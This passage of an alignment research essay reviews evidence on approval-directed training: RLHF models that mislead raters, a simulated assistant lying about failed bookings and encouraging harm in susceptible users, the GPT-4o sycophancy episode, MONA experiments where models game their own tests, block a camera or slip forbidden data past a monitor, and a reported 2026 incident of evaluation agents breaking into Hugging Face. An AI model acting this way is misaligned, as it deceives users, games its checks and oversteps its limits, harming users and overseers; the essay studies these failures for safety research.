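These errors were serious, and the people judging them missed them because training had removed the signs that would have given them away. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants. But the same problem can arise whenever a rater has predictable habits and a model is capable enough to exploit them.

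### Exploiting a few users

Developers can also train on feedback from users, which is free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with language models as the users. The simulated users gave feedback on an assistant's replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the assistant on the conversations that received the most positive and most negative feedback.

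In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give bad feedback if the assistant reports it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they rewarded it for supporting them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded good advice. The assistant learned to recognise the susceptible users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but gave the other 98% appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 users would include about two victims, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

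Each therapy conversation was only one reply long, but this short horizon did not prevent harm. Careless ratings from a small group of raters led to serious harm to that group but barely changed the model's average behaviour, which is what a developer is most likely to watch.

This evidence is limited because no real people took part and the researchers chose users whose feedback the assistant could exploit. Williams and colleagues replied that a small minority of such people would be enough for the problem to arise. They also noted that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

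### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

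The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

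This fits part of Christiano's prediction. The fault became obvious, developers corrected it within days, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement.

But before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because it had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Approval had helped to cause the fault, and OpenAI then took approval as evidence that the model was fine. It corrected the fault only after a much larger group of people had used the model and it had looked at more than whether they liked it.

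The correction was also fast partly because the change was large. Everyone received a noticeably different chatbot within two days, so people could compare it with the old one. Sharma and colleagues had documented a steadier form of sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The episode shows that people can quickly correct a sudden, widespread error in approval, but it gives little evidence that they would do the same for a gradual error or one that affects 2% of users.

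OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This fix would be risky for an approval-directed agent because it would bring back the incentive to influence later ratings.

### How far better judgement would help

Christiano wanted Hugh to have hours, hindsight and help from AI systems when making a judgment. Nobody in these experiments judged replies that way. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about a second, and Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes.

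There is good evidence that a better judge would make a large difference. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The standard of correctness came from people working without a time limit. Several people had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and people had also written the full sets of tests that exposed the bad programs. People could therefore judge both tasks well if they had long enough.

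Sharma and colleagues measured the gap in another way. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used a judge to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. The reward model chose truthful replies more often when the researchers simply added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was judging.

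Giving raters more time may not be enough. The first reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task imitated people who had no time limit, and it still led to a model that misled evaluators. But the reward model would have made mistakes of its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether the problem was the raters' judgement or the reward model's imitation of it. Arthur would face the same difficulty either way, because it also relies on predicted ratings.

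Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because that person is likely to share any misconception in the prompt. They didn't test this. If they are right, this is a problem for approval-direction, in which Hugh judges an agent that works for him. More thinking time would help him only if it led him to question his initial belief.

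The evidence on help from AI is weaker. Wen and colleagues listed several proposed methods, including AI critics and debates, but noted that most of the studies had not tested them on errors that mislead people. Christiano still counted feedback from combinations of people and AI among the straightforward ways to improve RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Williams and colleagues tried a simpler method, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard harmful simulated conversations before training.

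This filter often reduced the harm, but it also changed the form the harm took. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination, which the filter had more trouble recognising as harmful. In the therapy scenario, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline ones that remained. A filter is a much weaker aid than an assistant that helps a person investigate a reply, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well Hugh would do with good help. But it does show that partial help can push a model towards errors that the helper misses too.

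Most of these failures count against approval that people give quickly and with little information. An outside reader could easily see that a therapy chatbot shouldn't encourage drug use, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its launch. Arthur would have had no reason to make those mistakes if he had correctly predicted what Hugh would think after spending an afternoon studying the facts.

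Ryan Carey raised the problem that counts against approval-direction itself, which is that maximizing a rating favors actions that the rating wrongly scores highly. In every experiment where training produced a model that misled real or simulated people, the model moved towards whatever its judge failed to catch. A better judge misses fewer mistakes, but he is the person least likely to notice the ones that remain. Christiano's prediction of a half-hearted agent whose faults soon come to light is therefore wrong for this kind of error, even if Hugh is careful. The experiments don't test his claim that such an agent has no motive to resist correction, because none of them gave a model the chance to resist.

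## Approving each action versus rewarding results

On a third view, RLHF may be the wrong place to look for Christiano's proposal, because approval-direction is a way of training agents that act over many steps, and developers ordinarily train such agents differently. When a model only has to write one reply, approving its action is hard to distinguish from rewarding its result. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Filan in a podcast interview that RLHF as usually practised is "kind of MONA already", because developers optimize for a single response. The difference appears when a model works on a task for a day. Its developers can reward it for the result at the end of the day, or they can stop it after an hour and reward it for having a good approach.

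MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, takes the second approach. Lindner, Farquhar and colleagues published it in January 2025. They cite Christiano's 2014 essay as setting out "a similar conceptual target" and describe their own contribution as making the idea formal enough for experiments.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

MONA divides the reward for an action into two parts. The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is for what the action achieves at once, such as passing a test. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In each state s, training favours the action with the highest sum:

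$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards the agent later earns where MONA uses the overseer's approval, rᴬ. The agent in ordinary training learns foresight from what eventually scored well, whether or not anyone understands why it did. In MONA, as in Christiano's proposal, foresight comes from the overseer, so training encourages only preparations that make sense to her when the agent makes them.

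This is close to Arthur's rule, but like RLHF, MONA uses approval only in training, so it raises the same doubts about what guides the trained network.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what such an agent has reason to influence. They diagram the training set-up with arrows from an action to the things it affects, and from those things to the rewards used to reinforce that action. The agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to one of those rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the task, with a reward at every stage. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. MONA reinforces an action using only the current rewards, so the agent has a control incentive only over its immediate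 state and the two parts of its current reward.

The theorem formalizes Christiano's claim that Arthur has no reason to influence later ratings. It has the same limit as that claim, because the agent still has an incentive to control the approval for its current action. MONA is therefore meant only to reduce multi-step reward hacking to the easier problem of single-step reward hacking.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

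The main experiment used the coding task in which a model writes the tests for its own program. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for each problem and then the program, and another copy of the model scored the tests. The researchers trained models on 649 problems, with ten random seeds each for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it.

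After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating blatantly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

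Both models received a separate score for their tests, so scoring each step did not by itself prevent the hack. In ordinary training, the score for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so writing tests that were easy to pass increased the total reward. MONA removed this incentive because it did not use the program's reward to train the earlier step of writing tests. MONA differs in this way from most supervision of reasoning steps. Lindner said that some people had once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does, but that it now typically means rewarding individual steps and still optimizing their sum.

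Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since they were valid and correct. Lindner answered that training didn't push it towards them, and that the grader probably favoured more comprehensive tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. Lindner thought the grader's bias made it a better model of a human judge, who would find ten copies of one test odd without knowing what they were for. That is plausible for a hack this crude, but a more capable model could prepare one through steps that look like ordinary work, and a judge's ability to notice odd behaviour would then be little help.

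The task was also artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA did nothing to prevent a hack within the second step, in which the program checks for each test's input and returns the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this hack with a penalty for long programs.

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld for studying longer plans, in which an agent can block a camera. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can put both boxes in. The point for the second box would offset a hundred extra steps, and an episode lasts at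 most fifty, so blocking the camera earns more reward whenever the agent has time to finish.

The researchers simulated an overseer by calculating how well an agent that pushes in only one box would do from each position. By this measure, blocking the camera achieves nothing. They then trained agents with horizons from one step to the full fifty. With a horizon of one, the agent did the job as intended. With longer horizons, it began to block the camera, first from the starting positions where the trick took the fewest moves.

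With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but it could still do the job without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner had expected the errors to do more damage, though he agreed with Filan that random errors are a mild kind. People make systematic errors, and in the experiments on misled raters, models learned to exploit them.

In another test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task to a new agent. This shows that MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as make an agent less likely to find one. In the third environment, which involved loan applications, a model with ordinary training learned to get forbidden information past a monitor and use it, but a model trained with MONA did not.

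### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

MONA requires that the overseer's approval not depend on observing an action's results, because otherwise the agent would gain by influencing those results. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and approves each action according to the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a less extreme version on the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model completed the task, and the agent's approval depended on how well the frozen model scored. This kept the agent from coordinating its actions across steps, but it quickly learned to influence the frozen model instead, and the reward hacking returned.

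They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves of an action if it would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't watch what it does next.
3. She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen.
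4. She finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and uses her own score.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she judges the consequences.
6. The agent finishes it in the real environment, and she uses the reward it gets.

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because a plan is easier to judge than to devise.

Christiano was less strict about this, since he let Hugh rate actions days later, with the benefit of hindsight. Such a rating violates MONA's condition if Hugh has by then seen consequences that Arthur could influence.

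Approval can also depend on results when the overseer forecasts them. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what she imagines. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves of the paragraph because she imagines the finished book and expects it to sell well, but she doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI.

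Filan concluded that an overseer who is moderately good at forecasting may be the most dangerous kind. An overseer who can't see that a step will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who sees both the reward and the trick behind it will disapprove. But she may approve the step if she correctly predicts the reward and misses the trick, as she might with a complicated company structure that seems certain to make a profit. Lindner thought this combination unlikely when a person works through the consequences in her head, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Traders who notice a trick will bet on its success, and the overseer will see the resulting price but not the trick.

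This complicates Christiano's plan to strengthen the overseer. AI assistants may help her predict whether a plan will succeed before they help her understand how, which would leave her worse off than with no help. The assistants need to explain the plan as well as forecast its result, as Christiano's hope of "explicability" required.

### Approval from a trained judge

The overseer in Camera Dropbox had perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a small study from March 2026, Nathan Heath replaced this overseer with two trained classifiers. One predicted how likely the agent was to do the job as intended, and the other how likely it was to hack. The approval for an action was the first prediction minus the second.

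| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm the team's reported results but don't independently replicate them. Only the third row comes from new training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most configurations only once.

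The zero in the third row is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent that usually fails to push one box into a hole will rarely block a camera and then push in two. Heath acknowledges this and suggests that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because one of the classifiers was trained to recognise hacking from examples, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise it.

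### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make nearly the opposite recommendation, that evaluators see a simulated outcome before giving a rating. They blame some of RLHF's failures on asking people to rate advice as soon as they receive it. Those people have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself can make them too optimistic.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper who could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the shopper had to ask. The researchers scored the result at 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature she needed. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

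With ratings given straight after the conversation, the shopper's satisfaction rose steadily during training while her true score fell below zero, meaning that on average she would have been better off buying nothing. In one case the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when neither did. With ratings given after a simulated outcome, the true score rose during training and ended above zero, and the chatbot said that none of the products was suitable. Liang and colleagues report that their method also helped real people in an online study.

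Their explanation is that the simulator doesn't have access to the conversation. The chatbot can change what the shopper believes about a television, but not the simulated outcome once she gets it home. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot has no incentive to cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but risks encouraging multi-step hacks. They would keep relying on the judges' foresight and address single-step hacks by giving the judges better help.

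The two sets of results are compatible because the outcomes weren't equally reliable measures of good behavior. Whether a television has an 8K screen is a fact that the chatbot couldn't later change. In the loan task, the final score rewarded something the designers didn't want, so approval that gave the score more weight taught the agent the wrong behavior. Hindsight helps when a result is easier to judge than the action that produced it and the agent can't interfere with the result or its measurement. Shopping advice meets both conditions, but an agent's work over several days on a company's computers may meet neither.

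### What the safety costs

A MONA agent will earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, almost by definition, since it doesn't try to maximize the total. How much useful ability it loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval matches the long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better than an imitator because it chooses the action the expert would rate highest, which isn't always one she would have thought of.

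But it probably couldn't learn to play AlphaGo's famous Move 37, because the foresight behind the move surprised top players. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this was a poor example because Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, did not dismiss the move, and commentators seemed to grasp some of its point. He said better examples are openings whose merit becomes clear only after about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how much stronger than the amateur it became. Lindner was optimistic about such agents, because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would not have come up with himself.

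Developers could compromise by counting the rewards for the next few steps. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more prone to multi-step hacks, but there are exceptions. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, missing the −100 that follows. One that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the first. This rules out a general theorem that each extra step of foresight increases the reward.

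Step length matters just as much. If a step is too long, the whole hack may fit inside it, where MONA offers no protection. If it is too short, collecting approval becomes expensive. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan people couldn't recover from.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited damage and developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. Better monitoring was the easier remedy. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

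The MONA paper gives the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. A scanner catches the software, and the developers add a penalty for being caught. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no incentive to do this, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. OpenAI keeps its graders away from its models' reasoning for a similar reason.

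### How developers reward agents

Published methods for training agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points to a practical reason: labels for results are relatively easy to collect.

Rewards for results also work. In travel-planning experiments by Wu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model produced a fully correct itinerary 19.7% of the time after imitating good examples. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60.9% when only plans that passed every check were rewarded, and to 62.8% with partial credit. Both rewards were based on the finished plan, and training applied the score to every step that led to it.

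A single score at the end of a long task gives little indication of which steps helped, so researchers have looked for ways to reward steps as well. Most of these rewards still come from results:

- *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and gives credit for progress.
- *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, a measure of how much it drew on earlier text, to trace which steps contributed to the final response. The final result then determines whether training reinforces or penalizes them.
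- *TRCA* (2026) scores the change that each action causes in the environment and combines this with the final outcome.
- *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model judge every turn, which looks more like approval. But the judge sees what happened next, and the reward for each turn also includes the final outcome.

MONA's condition excludes all four, and their purpose also differs from MONA's. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies when an agent that maximizes its step rewards will take the same actions as one that maximizes the final outcome. Step rewards that pass this test make learning easier without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Developers want this if the outcome reward is sound. If the outcome reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit, the step rewards preserve the exploit, whereas MONA is designed to make the two kinds of agent behave differently in that case.

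The same analysis points to a risk in relying on approval, because a score based only on the latest record can miss earlier evidence that changes the value of an action. An overseer who judges one action at a time therefore needs to know the history behind it, which may be a lot to read on a long task.

Rewarding individual steps creates its own opportunities for reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that one main cause is adding up the scores of successive steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. The agent can raise the total by adding more steps that score 0.9, even if they are pointless. If training uses the lowest score instead, adding these steps doesn't help, because the lowest score is still 0.2. MONA avoids this problem by not adding up the scores. But it is still exposed to another problem, described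 in *The Horizon Gap* (2026). Judges tend to reward steps that look plausible over steps that are correct, unless their training includes some independent check.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model for scientific work whose developers came closer than these to judging actions directly. Training gives each complete session one reward for its outcome, then reduces the credit for any message in which an annotator has marked a definite procedural error. The developers therefore disapprove of particular actions even in sessions that succeed. But they don't reward an action for being a good idea. A message with no marked error gets its credit from the session's result, so if the agent prepares a hack in a way that the annotator doesn't recognise as an error, success will reinforce the preparation.

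None of these methods trains an agent solely on approval of its steps. They come mainly from published research, so they are only indirect evidence of what the largest companies do in private.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

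METR's account supports the claim that capable agents will go far outside their task to learn about the process that scores them. We can only infer whether rewards for results made them do so. Such rewards give an agent reason to study the scorer and to take preparatory steps that no overseer would approve. But an agent trained on approval would also have some reason to study its judge, and other parts of training may have contributed. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical agents, some on results and others on approval, as Farquhar and colleagues did on a much smaller scale with the coding task.

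The incident is more directly relevant to their advice to leave MONA for later. They gave that advice partly because people were using AI agents in relatively low-stakes ways, but an evaluation in which agents can break into another company is not low-stakes.
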